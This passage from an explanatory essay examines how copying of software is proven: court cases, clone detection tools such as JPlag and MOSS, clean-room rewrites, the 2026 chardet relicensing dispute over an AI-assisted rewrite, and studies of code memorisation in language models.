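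The other matches are harder to explain without copying. Both programs had a second, rearranged copy of the table, which was almost entirely superfluous and was in Johnson's program only because two of the company's engineers had misunderstood each other. Both had the same three instructions in the same place, left over from a feature that Johnson had abandoned. Both also had a bug that blocked calls to every dispatcher on a base station when only one was busy. Johnson's program examined incoming signals 56 bits at a time because its Intel chip could not handle more. Uniden's program also examined 56 bits at a time, although its Hitachi chip could handle more and doing so would have caught more errors.

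A Uniden engineer testified that he had included the three instructions on purpose, in case the company later wanted the feature. Judge MacLaughlin thought it more likely that Uniden had carried them over without realizing it while translating Johnson's program for a different chip. Uniden also produced a side-by-side comparison showing that the two programs did not match line by line. This did not persuade him, because such a translation changes the number of instructions a step needs. He granted a preliminary injunction, which stops sales until the trial, so he was deciding what Johnson would probably prove.

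MacLaughlin cited an earlier case with similar reasoning, in which two video games both showed the wrong score when the player destroyed a particular alien.

English judges reason about factual copying in much the same way, though they describe protection differently. In *Ibcos Computers Ltd v Barclays Mercantile Highland Finance Ltd* (1994), Justice Jacob considered similarities in the unimportant parts of a program as well as the important ones when deciding whether there was copying, because "it is often identity of trivial matter which traps a copyist". On protection, he rejected the American division between idea and expression. He said copyright can protect a sufficiently detailed idea, and that the line is a question of degree.

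Justice Zacaroli quoted that remark in the High Court of Justice case *PQ Systems Europe Ltd & Anor. v Jeff Aughton & Anor* (2023). Jeff Aughton had written a charting program called ProSPC while working for PQ. After leaving, he wrote a competing program, InSPC, which he said he had started from scratch. He had deleted the source code of both ProSPC and the first version of InSPC, so the experts had to reconstruct it from the compiled programs. Reconstruction loses all the comments, and the experts agreed that comparing the reconstructed code was of limited value.

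One similarity that mattered was a list of chart types. Both programs gave each type a reference number, and the numbers had gaps. "Histogram" was 1 and the next entry, "Pareto", was 5. Aughton accepted that the order and numbering were arbitrary, yet they were almost identical in the two programs. He pointed out that ProSPC misspelled "individuals" as "invividuals" while InSPC spelled it correctly, and that one chart had a different number. Zacaroli answered that Aughton could have copied the list and corrected the spelling, and that the number had changed because Aughton had inserted a new chart before it. Aughton then suggested that he might have taken both lists from a book, the internet or a scrap of paper. The judge did not think a book would have the same gaps.

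The list mattered partly because Aughton had denied looking at ProSPC when he wrote InSPC. It showed that this denial was untrue, which made the judge, Zacaroli, more willing to believe the rest of the evidence against Aughton. Zacaroli did not treat the list as proof that Aughton had copied a substantial part of ProSPC.

A shared mistake points to copying only if other people would seldom make it. Many programmers compare version numbers as plain text, which wrongly puts 2.9 above 2.10 because 9 comes after 1. Two unrelated programs may therefore both have this bug. Even a rare mistake shows only that the two programs have a common source, since both programmers may have copied from a third program.

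### Nine lines in Android

Literal copying can involve only a few lines of code. In *Oracle v. Google*, the dispute over Google's use of Java in its Android phone system, one claim concerned a nine-line function called `rangeCheck`. It checks that the start of a range does not come after its end, and that neither lies outside the list. Joshua Bloch wrote it at Sun Microsystems, the company that created Java and that Oracle later bought. After moving to Google, he used the same nine lines in sorting code that ended up in Android.

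The jury found in 2012 that `rangeCheck` infringed. Judge William Alsup, who programs, said at the trial that he had written similar code a hundred times. He called the copying innocent and inconsequential, since the original file had 3,179 lines. But he let the finding stand, and so did the appeals court in 2014, which refused to excuse the copying as trivial.

Without Bloch, the nine lines would have been weaker evidence of copying. Any competent programmer would make the same three checks, probably in a similar order. The exact names and error messages are more distinctive, but there are few of them. The court did not have to rely on the match because everyone knew how the function got from one company to the other.

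Two programs can also share only a small proportion of their code when copying is undisputed. Humphreys' *Infringement of copyright in software* describes *Cantor Fitzgerald v Tradition*, an English case about programmers who moved to a competitor. The copying that the competitor admitted amounted to only 2% of its own code. The judge considered listing variables in the same order a powerful sign of copying if the order makes no difference to the program.

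### Clone types and similarity scores

Software researchers use the word "clone" for a piece of code that resembles another, and usually distinguish four types:

| Type | What changes | A clone of `is_newer` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing except layout and comments | The same function without its comment |
| 2 | Names as well | `left` and `right` become `v1` and `v2` |
| 3 | Some statements as well | The copier deletes `spare = 17` and adds a check for empty input |
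| 4 | The whole structure, but not what the code does | A function that calls a library to compare the versions |

Two programs can be clones without any copying, because the last type of clone includes any two independent programs that do the same job.

JPlag and MOSS, two programs for detecting plagiarised code, look for the first three types. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, describe how they work. JPlag converts each program into a sequence of tokens, which are grammatical elements such as "loop", "assignment" and "function call", not the word pieces that a language model reads. If a copier renames every variable in `is_newer`, the tokens stay the same. JPlag then looks for runs of tokens that occur in both programs, ignores the short runs, and reports how much of each program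 the remaining runs cover.

Suppose one program has 100 tokens and the other has 60, and they share runs of 20, 16 and 8 tokens. JPlag's usual minimum match length for Python is 12 tokens, so it ignores the run of 8 and counts 36 matching tokens. That is 36% of the first program and 60% of the second, and the average of the two percentages is 48%. All three figures are correct, so anyone who quotes a similarity score should say which one it is.

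MOSS turns every short run of tokens into a number, so that identical runs always give the same number. Storing all the numbers would take too much space, so MOSS compares a few neighbouring numbers at a time and keeps the smallest. If the numbers are 17, 4, 52, 23, 8 and 31, and MOSS compares three at a time, it keeps 4 and 8. Another program with the same passage produces the same six numbers, so MOSS keeps the same two. It then compares programs by the numbers it kept, which are called fingerprints.

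Both tools ignore comments and names, so they are good at detecting similar code even after someone has changed these. But this also discards some of the best evidence, such as the misspelling "verison" appearing in both programs. The tools also don't distinguish a routine loop from a peculiar one, so a high score is a reason for someone to read the two programs closely.

There is also no agreed score above which code counts as copied. Moumoula and colleagues mention a study of short functions that treated a JPlag score of 70% as a match. They also note that the maintainer of chardet, a Python library, cited a score of 1.29% as evidence that an AI-assisted rewrite was independent of the old version. Moumoula and colleagues chose 25% for their own experiments after finding that rewrites of unrelated projects scored no more than 10.5% against each other.

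### How often code matches anyway

Mark Gabel and Zhendong Su published the best-known measurement of how often code matches by chance in 2010. They tested how much of each of 6,000 software projects they could assemble from pieces of other people's code, using a collection of 420 million lines. They found that most code was not unique at lengths of roughly one to seven lines. A match of that length is therefore poor evidence of copying by itself, and `rangeCheck` is barely longer. Gabel and Su did not check where the matches came from, so some were presumably copies.

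Programmers copy a great deal. In the 2017 DéjàVu study, Cristina Lopes and colleagues examined 428 million files from 4.5 million GitHub projects, excluding forks, which are openly declared copies of a whole project, and found only 85 million distinct files. In JavaScript, only 6% of files were distinct, largely because projects include complete copies of the libraries they use. A long match between a defendant's program and a plaintiff's repository may therefore come from a third project, and sometimes the plaintiff will turn out not to have written the code.

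In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave six language models a set of programming-contest problems and compared the answers with solutions that people had submitted before 2020. They measured cosine similarity, which compares the words in two programs and is 1 when both use the same words in the same proportions. When a model saw only the problem, average similarity to the human solution was between 0.21 and 0.32, depending on the model and the programming language. When the model also saw the human solution and had to revise it, the average was between 0.50 and 0.85.

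The two ranges don't overlap, which gives some support for inferring copying from similarity. But they are ranges of averages, so scores for individual programs could still overlap. The measure also ignores word order. And the human solutions were old enough that they could have been in the models' training data, so the lower range can't be assumed to reflect only independent work.

Names may also be becoming weaker evidence of copying. Xu and colleagues found that models prefer long descriptive names with underscores, such as `max_length`, and that people's code is moving the same way. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the share of Python function names in this style rose from 40.7% to 49.8% in the repositories they studied, although some of these trends began before language models were common. Similar commenting habits may be weak evidence too, because Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues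 (2024), in *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code*, found that the ratio of comments to code was the most consistent clue that a model had written something. If two programs share this sort of style, it may be because models wrote both.

A low similarity score is weak evidence that nobody copied. Moumoula and colleagues tested similarity scores on code whose origin was known. They gave AI coding agents full access to six copyleft projects and told them to rebuild each one from scratch. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag, including six below 5%. Scores also varied widely between runs with identical instructions. The researchers ran each combination of agent and project three times, and in 7 of the 18 combinations the three scores fell on both sides of 25%.

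They then looked for traces that a rewrite might leave behind, such as distinctive strings, unusual numbers, configuration settings and the outside libraries a program uses. The rewrites kept 48% of these traces on average, 35 percentage points more than unrelated projects shared with the originals. The researchers had also written their own version of each project from a description of what it should do, without the original at hand. On four of the six projects, the rewrites had no more of the traces than these independent versions, so the overlap is weaker evidence of copying than it first appears.

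Six projects are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers did not look for shared bugs or misspellings, which might have been better evidence of copying. But most of the similarities that had looked like traces of the original could have come from the task.

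## How is independent creation argued, and can AI-written code claim it?

A defendant can answer evidence of access and similarity by showing that they made the work without copying. The copyright scholar William Patry (2005), in *Independent Creation*, traces this answer to an English case of 1807 and calls it a cornerstone of copyright law. Without it, songs that are similar because they share a style would infringe one another, and copyright would work like a patent.

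US courts did not always accept independent creation as a defence. Judge Learned Hand rejected it in *Hein v. Harris*, an early music case, and the Second Circuit affirmed his decision in 1910. Hand disowned that holding in 1936 as "plainly an inadvertence".

### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof includes a burden of production, which is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point, and a burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the judge or jury. The plaintiff in a copyright case starts with both. Evidence of access and similarity then creates a presumption of copying, and the defendant has to produce evidence to rebut it or risk losing. US courts have disagreed about whether the defendant also takes on the burden of persuasion.

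The Fourth Circuit's *Keeler Brass Company v. Continental Brass Company* (1988) concerned a drawer handle that Keeler had drawn in an oriental style. A furniture designer showed a sketch of it to Lynn Fouts, who designed hardware for a competitor's sales agent, and asked him for something similar. Fouts testified that he took away only a tracing of the drawer front with marks for the screws, and that he did not use Keeler's drawing. The trial judge held that Keeler had raised a presumption of copying, that the defendants had rebutted it, and that Keeler had not proved copying on the evidence as a whole.

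Keeler argued on appeal that the defendants should have had to prove independent creation. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, because independent creation is not an affirmative defence. An affirmative defence, such as fair use, gives a further reason why the defendant should not be liable. A defendant who claims independent creation is denying that they copied, and the plaintiff has to prove copying.

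The rule matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. If a judge thinks copying and independent creation are equally likely, the plaintiff loses under the Fourth Circuit's rule, but the defendant would lose if it had the burden of persuasion.

Keeler had relied on two Ninth Circuit decisions from 1981 and 1985 that arguably moved this burden of proof to the defendant. By 2005, Patry counted the Ninth among six circuits that left it with the plaintiff. He thought some Second Circuit panels still got this wrong, citing *Repp v. Webber* (1997) and *Procter & Gamble v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1999). The best discussion he knew of was in a trade-secrets case, *Moore v. Kulicke & Soffa* (2003), where the Third Circuit describes a lawyer telling the trial judge that the burden of proof was "a little slippery here".

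### Witnesses, drafts and common sources

Fouts won largely because the trial judge believed him. Fouts could explain where his design came from, and the main motif in both drawings, a Chinese key pattern, had been common since antiquity. His handle was also more curved and ornate than Keeler's and had different finger holes.

Other people's testimony can be even more useful. HunterMaclean's *The Benefit of the Independent Creation Rule* describes a case in which a composer named McGee said he had no access to the plaintiff's song, and members of a chorus testified that they had watched him compose his own. The plaintiff could not contradict them or establish any link between his own song and McGee, so the court ruled for McGee as a matter of law. The opinion in *Selle v. Gibb*, reproduced by MIT OpenCourseWare, mentions that Selle also failed to refute the Bee Gees' account of how they wrote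 "How Deep Is Your Love".

Such testimony can outweigh a strong match. Suppose access and similarity make copying 90% likely, or odds of nine to one. If the witnesses' testimony is 20 times as likely when the composer worked independently as when he copied, the odds of copying become nine to twenty, and its probability falls to about 31%.

Drafts can show how a work was made without relying on anyone's memory, but only for the stages they record. In *Ty v. GMA*, the finished pig looked more like Squealer than the designer's drawing did, and the drawing could not show why. In *PQ Systems*, Aughton said he had started from scratch, but he had deleted his first version's source code, which might have supported his claim.

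A defendant can also argue that both works drew on an earlier source. Cronin comments on a 1976 Ninth Circuit case in which the owner of the song "Tiny Bubbles" sued over music in a film about wine. One issue on appeal was whether the defendants had to prove that the older composition they relied on was not itself an infringement. The court upheld the judgment for the defendants.

In code cases, a common source such as an old manual helps the defendant only if the source's text did not come from the plaintiff, because copying through an intermediate copy is still copying.

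### Clean rooms

A clean room lets a company create evidence in advance that it wrote its code independently. One team studies the original program and writes a specification of what it does. Another team, which never sees the original, writes new code from the specification. In *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives the most famous example, Compaq's 1982 clone of IBM's BIOS, the software that starts a computer.

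Altai set up something similar after Computer Associates sued it in August 1988. According to Judge George Pratt's trial opinion, Claude Arney, the employee who had brought the code with him, first identified the parts of Altai's program that he had copied. He went through the program with James Williams, who had recruited him. Williams did not look at Computer Associates' code himself.

On legal advice, Williams then shut Arney out of the project and locked the code away. He divided the rewrite among eight other programmers who had not worked on the old program. They could not see it, and Williams forbade them to talk to Arney. He worked out which services the new program had to request from the operating system, mainly by looking at an Altai product that predated the copying. He gave the programmers a short description of each service, and they wrote the code to obtain it. The rewrite took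 about six work-months and ended in mid-November 1988. The Second Circuit notes that Altai still had to pay $364,444 for the version Arney had written.

The separation was not perfect. Computer Associates argued that Williams could have learned something from Arney and passed it on in his descriptions. Pratt did not decide whether this amounted to access, but assumed that Altai had it. He found that Altai's programmers had not used the code and had tried in good faith to avoid it, and then he compared the two programs. Altai's precautions therefore helped to show that it had not copied, although they did not prove that it had no opportunity to do so.

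In *NEC v. Intel*, Intel claimed that NEC had copied the microcode of Intel's 8086 and 8088 chips, the small built-in instructions a processor uses to carry out each command. Tech Monitor reported that, in a clean-room experiment, an engineer with no access to either company's microcode wrote his own for the same kind of hardware. NEC claimed that his microcode was very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences.

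Altai needed its clean-room code to differ from the original, but NEC benefited from clean-room code that resembled Intel's microcode. If an engineer who could not have copied Intel's microcode still wrote something close to it, the hardware and the task probably explain much of the resemblance between NEC's own version and Intel's. Cudahy had wanted this kind of comparison in *Selle*, to show how often such similarities arise without copying.

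Judge William Gray ruled in 1989 that copyright protects microcode, but Tech Monitor reported that he found Intel had failed to prove infringement by NEC. The trade website Smarter MSP quotes the court as calling the clean-room microcode "persuasive evidence" for NEC. But the clean-room microcode was one engineer's attempt, and another engineer might have made different choices.

### What a coding agent can offer

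Someone who uses an AI model to write code may truthfully testify that they never saw the original, but the model wrote the code and may have been trained on it. Asking the model where a function came from isn't much help either, because it produces the answer by predicting tokens, as it produced the function, and has no access to a record of its training.

A coding agent can leave better evidence of what it consulted than a human programmer. Such an agent is a model connected to tools that let it open files, run commands and correct its mistakes over many steps. The software can log every prompt, every file the agent opens and every version of the code. A complete log shows which files the agent opened, whereas the judge had to take Fouts's word that he had not used Keeler's drawing.

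But a log of the session doesn't show what the model was trained on. A company could give an agent only a specification, in an empty folder with no internet access, and the model might still have memorised the original. The company could avoid this problem by using a model whose training ended before the original appeared, but that won't work for code that has been public for twenty years.

### The chardet dispute

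In March 2026, a dispute of this kind broke out over chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006 by translating Mozilla's code into Python. He released it under the LGPL, a copyleft licence that lets any program use a library but requires modified versions of the library to keep the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, says in *chardet rewrite controversy* that it is downloaded over 130 million times a month.

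Blanchard had wanted to change the licence for years, because it had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes him lamenting in 2021 that there was no way to do it. On 2 March 2026 (Heather Meeker, *The Chardet Controversy*), he released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays. He had produced it in five days with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and described it as a ground-up rewrite. It kept the same name and public interface, so existing programs could switch to it without changes.

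Pilgrim, who had left the public internet in 2011, returned two days after the release to object. In a post that Willison quotes, he wrote that the maintainers had no right to relicense the project. He argued that their claim of a complete rewrite was irrelevant because they had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", and that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

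Blanchard acknowledged that he had worked on the old code for over a decade and that the strict separation of a traditional clean room "did not exist here". But he argued that a clean room is only a means of ensuring that new code does not derive from old code, and that he could show the same thing by measurement. JPlag, the token-matching tool, gave a maximum similarity of 1.29% between the new version and the previous one, while other releases had mostly scored between 80% and 93%. He added that he had started in an empty repository with no access to the old source tree, and had told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code.

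Both men overstated their case. Exposure to the original code establishes access, but access does not prove copying. Pratt assumed access against Altai, and Altai's rewrite still did not infringe. A low similarity score doesn't prove independent creation either. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would also score low, though most people would say it derived from the original.

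Blanchard later published transcripts of the sessions and a list of the old source files that Claude had read:

| Old file | Why Claude read it | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| `charsets.py` | Blanchard told it to | Which encodings belong to which era |
| `create_language_model.py`, `languages.py` | Blanchard told it to | Character substitutions, and which languages use which encodings |
| `__init__.py` | Blanchard wanted to compare versions | Names and types of parameters |
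| `universaldetector.py`, and `__init__.py` again | Claude's subagents decided to | A threshold of 0.20, a table of renamed encodings and some default behaviour |

So Claude did have access to parts of the old source, contrary to Blanchard's first statement. He considers `universaldetector.py` the most serious case. Subagents, helper processes that an agent starts for part of a task, read all 567 lines of it, including design patterns that came from Mozilla. But the dated commits show, as a designer's dated drafts would, that Claude had finished the new detection engine two days earlier, so the engine cannot have come from this reading.

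Blanchard also argues that he wrote most of what Claude read. He credits himself with 510 of the 567 lines on the basis of `git blame`, which assigns each line to whoever last changed it. `git blame` is weak evidence of authorship, because if Blanchard renamed one variable in a line Pilgrim wrote, it would credit the whole line to Blanchard. It assigns Pilgrim no lines in version 7.0.0, but that shows little more than the absence of word-for-word copying.

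Claude had also learned a good deal about chardet in training. When Blanchard asked it to describe the library from memory, it explained the main components in detail, including the pairs of tables that chardet used to check whether a sequence of bytes was valid, but it left out several components, got some of the structure wrong and invented names for things that have none in the code. Blanchard concludes that chardet's source was in the training data. Willison thinks so too, but says there is no way to confirm it. Claude's knowledge of the design could come partly from documentation or from the Mozilla research paper behind it, and it does not show whether the model had memorised any of the code.

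Blanchard's best evidence is the code itself. The 47 tokens that JPlag matched between the old and new versions were import statements, routine command-line setup code, and a list of language codes that it matched with an unrelated series of settings. The old program ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each with its own running score, while the new one passes the text through twelve steps in sequence. Some data is identical, but often for a good reason. For example, if an encoding has no curly opening quotation mark, the obvious substitute is a straight one.

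Blanchard also makes a common-source argument. Encoding detectors from Firefox, Google and IBM use many of the same techniques as chardet 7, so the problem itself may lead programmers to them. NEC made a similar argument. Blanchard's argument is weaker for IBM's detector, which he acknowledges was inspired by the same Mozilla paper as chardet.

The Build's *You never actually own a project* sided with Pilgrim, while Willison leaned towards considering the rewrite legitimate. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current GPL and LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL, because as far as he knew nobody had identified copyrightable expression from the old versions in it. This seems a better argument for Blanchard than his own claim that the work is independent, because even if the old code influenced Claude, Pilgrim would have to show that the new version contains protected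 expression from it.

According to chardet's changelog, the licence changed again on 24 March, to 0BSD, which does not require attribution. Blanchard says this avoids the question of whether anyone can own copyright in AI-generated code. He also acknowledges that no court has ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite like his.

### What a similarity score is worth

The rewriting experiments of Moumoula and colleagues started from the chardet dispute. The 54 ground-up rewrites were part of a set of 69, all by agents that had access to the original. The other 15 were rewrites of one face-swapping program by five agents, each using three prompts. A person pasted in fixed prompts but never edited the code, and the agents repaired their work until it passed a set of tests or they could get no further. All 15 face-swapping rewrites passed, as did 46 of the other 54.

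How much of the copying JPlag could detect depended heavily on the prompt. Median similarity to the face-swapping program was 64% when the researchers asked for new names but the same file layout, 51% when they asked for a different programming style, and 22% when they asked for a ground-up redesign. The initial rewrite typically took 18 minutes.

Scores could change greatly when an agent repeated the same ground-up rewrite. Claude's three attempts at one project, a tool for setting up private networks, scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Differences between identical runs accounted for 61% of the variation in scores, and the choice of agent accounted for almost none, so identical runs often fell on both sides of the researchers' 25% line. All 18 combinations of agent and project had at least one score below that line, so anyone who wants a low score can run the agent three times and publish the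 lowest result.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much a low score should count. The highest score between rewrites of unrelated projects was 10.5%, and 22 of the 54 ground-up rewrites (41%) scored no higher than that against their own original. A score in this range is therefore about 2.5 times as likely for unrelated code as for a rewrite by an agent that had the source. If copying seemed 80% likely beforehand, such a score would reduce this to about 62%. That reduction may be too generous to the defendant, because independent programs for the same job would probably have more in common than unrelated ones.

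Chardet's score of 1.29% is within this range, and Moumoula and colleagues conclude that it is compatible with either explanation. It is also below the lowest score among their 54 rewrites, 1.8%, so it may be somewhat better evidence than a score of 10%. But their projects were mostly applications built on machine-learning libraries, and they warn that results may differ for a library like chardet, whose value is in its own algorithms.

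A low similarity score can be misleading. By Blanchard's own figures, versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 of chardet have an average similarity of only 3.3%, because he added so much new material to 6.0.0, but that version still contained the old detection code unchanged. The maximum score for the same two versions is 80%.

Similarity scores would matter less if rewrites kept traces of the original that independent programs lacked. To test this, the researchers compared the rewrites with their own independent versions of the six projects, which had the same role as the clean-room microcode in *NEC v. Intel*. On average, the independent versions used 54% of the original's outside libraries, the same share as the rewrites. They also contained slightly more of the original's distinctive strings, numbers and other small details, about 50% compared with 44% for the rewrites.

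In a random pair of one rewrite and one independent version, the rewrite would have more of the original's libraries about 45% of the time and more of the other details about 40% of the time, counting ties as half. These estimates are rough because there were only six independent versions. The comparison does no better than guessing because a face-swapping program needs much the same image-processing and machine-learning libraries whoever writes it. Finding those libraries in a rewrite therefore does not by itself show copying.

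The independent versions were not ideal comparisons. Their author had read the originals, as Blanchard had read the old chardet, and extended the new versions after seeing the first results. Two projects also showed the opposite result, with the rewrites keeping more of the original's details on average than the independent version did. The gap was only about 6 percentage points for a speech-generating program and about 31 points for the private-network tool, though the independent version of that tool lacked some of its functions.

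Moumoula and colleagues conclude that records of how an agent worked are better evidence than any score of its output. In their experiment, only the prompts, logs and workspace contents showed that the agents had the original. A developer who claims to have used a clean room should therefore keep these records and admit that they cannot rule out copying from the model's training data.

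## How is memorised code found in a model's output?

Finding memorised code requires comparing the model's output with existing code, because a coding agent's logs don't show which code was memorised. If the training data is public, researchers can give the model the start of a training file and check whether it writes the rest, or let it write freely and search the training data for matches. If the training data is secret, they have to search public code instead.

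Researchers report rates of memorised code from well under 1% to more than half. Most of the spread comes from which code they tested and how close a match they required, so a rate means little without those details.

### Completing a training file

In a completion test, researchers split a passage of training data into a prefix and a suffix. They give the model the prefix, have it choose the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), and count a success if the output matches the suffix exactly. The suffix is usually 50 tokens, or about five lines of code.

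Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, ran an early version of this test on Python. They cut 150-token passages from files with at least five duplicates on GitHub, gave CodeGen-2B-Mono the first 100 tokens of each, and kept the passages whose last 50 tokens it wrote exactly. They then picked 1,000 of these passages and gave various models only tokens 51 to 100. CodeGen-Mono-16B, the largest model in the same family as CodeGen-2B-Mono, completed 47% of the passages.

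The 47% figure is useful for little beyond comparing models. It doesn't mean that the model had memorised 47% of its training data, since a smaller model of the same family had already completed every passage in the test.

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, did not use this preselection. They tested StarCoder2, a family of models with public training data, on 1,000 passages of Java. Given 250 tokens, the version with 15 billion weights reproduced the next 50 exactly for 54.9% of the passages. But every passage had more than three duplicates in the training data, so the sample wasn't typical either.

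Many of the passages weren't really code. The same model completed 76% of the licence notices and 81% of the dictionaries and similar blocks of data, but only 35% of the ordinary program logic. More than a fifth of the passages it completed were licence text, and a programmer wouldn't sue over a copy of the Apache licence, for example.

The exact-match rule also misses a lot of memorised code. It doesn't count a memorised function if the model renames one variable within the suffix, or a memorised passage if the model needs a different prompt to produce it. Few users type 250 tokens of somebody else's file before asking for help, so the test is a better measure of what a model can reproduce than of what it usually reproduces.

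### Searching the training data

In a more realistic test in 2021, GitHub researcher Albert Ziegler searched Copilot's training data for long word-for-word matches with 453,780 Python suggestions the tool had made to about 300 employees. After he excluded matches such as standard lists and number sequences, 41 cases remained, or about one per user every ten weeks. Each had appeared in at least ten training files.

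That is rare for one programmer, but at the same rate a million users would receive about 100,000 such suggestions a week. Ziegler's search counted only long exact matches, so it would have missed shorter or slightly edited copies.

In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied CodeParrot, a small Python model with 1.5 billion weights and about 50 gigabytes of public training data. They prompted it with only the marker that opens a file, collected 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens each, and used a clone detector to find exact matches of at least six lines with the training data. They found 40,125 different matching snippets, the longest of them 53 lines.

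The researchers read 381 randomly chosen snippets. Of these, 216 contained licence or copyright text and 129 contained import statements, the lines at the top of a file that name the libraries it uses. Such text would be expected from a model that starts with an empty file. When the researchers gave the model the first line of a function instead, more of the matches contained program logic, such as calls to other functions and error handling.

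Free sampling can find memorised code that nobody thought to look for, but only if the model happens to write it. The number of different snippets found in CodeParrot's output was still rising when the researchers stopped. The first 15,000 outputs contained 32,666, and the next 5,000 added more than 7,000. The six-line minimum is also low by Gabel and Su's measurements, so some of the shortest matches may be code that CodeParrot would have written without memorising it.

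### When the training data is secret

Yang and colleagues also tried two larger models, InCoder and StarCoder. InCoder's developers had described their sources but not published the exact dataset, so the researchers searched GitHub for the output. They ranked each model's outputs by how much more confident a large model was in them than a small one, because a large model memorises more of the unusual passages. They found matching code on GitHub for 81 of InCoder's top 100 outputs and 75 of StarCoder's. These figures show that the ranking works, but they don't measure how often either model repeats code, because the outputs weren't a random sample.

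A search like this misses private repositories and anything the owner has since deleted. It can also find the wrong source, since the same code may appear in many places on GitHub.

Another approach starts from the code that may have been copied. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) collected 7,347 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from 146 popular copyleft projects. Each method had at least ten lines and was public by the end of 2020, well before OpenAI trained GPT-4-turbo. The researchers gave GPT-4-turbo the first line of each method and the comment describing it, asked for the rest five times, and used JPlag to compare the answers with the original. They treated a score above 70% as suspicious, after reading a selection of answers that scored above and below that line.

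For 3.35% of the methods, at least one of the five answers was suspicious. The figure is 1.48% if the five scores are averaged. For most methods, JPlag detected nothing in common between the original and any of the answers.

When the researchers added the rest of the class to the prompt, the 3.35% rose to 19.5%. They warn that a developer who accepts one piece of copyleft code may therefore receive more. That could well happen, but the experiment doesn't show that memorisation caused all of the increase. The rest of the class also contains the variables and helper methods the model has to work with, which leaves fewer ways to write the missing method.

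One example shows how hard it is to identify a source. GPT-4-turbo reproduced a method called `minimumBribes` with a JPlag score of 100%, including the message "Too chaotic", which was not in the prompt. The message must have come from the training data. But `minimumBribes` solves a well-known puzzle from the programming website HackerRank that requires this message, so the model could have learned it from any of the many solutions online.

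### LiCoEval's test for striking similarity

*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tried to turn the legal idea of striking similarity into a rule that a computer can apply. This required a level of similarity that a model's output reaches only when the model was trained on the code it matches.

They took WizardCoder, a model with public training data, and chose 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 that had no close match in it. For each function, WizardCoder got everything up to the body, including the description, and wrote the body. Similarity of text alone did not separate the two groups, because WizardCoder sometimes matched an unseen function perfectly. So the researchers looked at the results and settled on four conditions:

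- The original function's body has more than ten lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decisions in the code plus one, is more than 3.
- The two versions score above 0.6 on at least one of three measures of text similarity.
- They share at least one identical comment.

Of the functions that WizardCoder had seen, 24 met all four conditions. None of the unseen ones did.

The `is_newer` function is just long and complex enough to qualify. But if a model reproduced it and corrected "verison" to "version" in its only comment, the output would fail the last condition. The researchers accept that their rule misses copies like this, because they wanted to be sure about the ones it catches.

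They tested the rule with WizardCoder and a second model, Poro, on 20,000 new functions, half of which were not in the training data. It flagged 33 outputs, all from functions in the training data. Five developers and three lawyers then compared these outputs with the originals, and on average each ruled out independent creation for 32 of the 33. The reviewers saw only pairs that the rule had already flagged, so their agreement is weaker support than it sounds. Nobody checked whether they would also have ruled out independent creation for functions outside the training data.

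The researchers then ran the test on 14 models with 4,187 functions from widely copied files. Whenever an output met the rule, they asked the model for the licence:

| Model | Strikingly similar outputs | Correct licence |
|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B | 91 (2.17%) | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 74% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 13 (0.31%) | 23% |
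| GLM-4-9B | 0 | – |

The licence scores make the models look better than they are, because the Apache licence covers 62% of the functions in the benchmark and a model that always guessed Apache would score fairly well. Only Claude got any copyleft licences right, two out of five, and GPT-4o got none of its six.

The rule does not strictly exclude independent creation. The second set of unseen functions is the fair test, because the researchers chose the rule after seeing the first set. Even with no false matches among 10,000 functions, the true rate could be up to about 0.03%. Many of those functions were too short or simple to meet the rule, or had no comments. If only a third were eligible, the limit among eligible functions would be about 0.09%, or four false matches in the whole benchmark. That could account for the one match from Llama 3 8B, but not for GPT-4o's 47.

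The bigger problem is that the researchers set the rule using a weak model. WizardCoder solved 52% of the problems in a standard programming test, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 92%, and current models are much better. A stronger model may more often produce the same code, and the same obvious comment, without copying. A match under the rule is good evidence that a model was trained on something very like the original, but the false-match rate for newer models is unknown.

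### What makes memorisation more likely

Repetition in the training data has the clearest effect. Salerno and colleagues could control it by fine-tuning StarCoder2, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. They used 20,000 Java files from copyleft projects, which StarCoder2's developers had excluded from the original training data, and went through them three times. The table gives the share of 50-token suffixes that the largest model completed exactly:

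| Times the passage appeared in the new data | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| Twice | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| Three times | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than three times | 30.0% | 60.9% |

A single extra copy made a big difference. The middle column shows that the model could complete some passages before it had trained on these files, so completing a passage doesn't prove that the model memorised it from them. The researchers had removed near-duplicates of the old training data, so either they missed some or the model could predict the code without having seen it.

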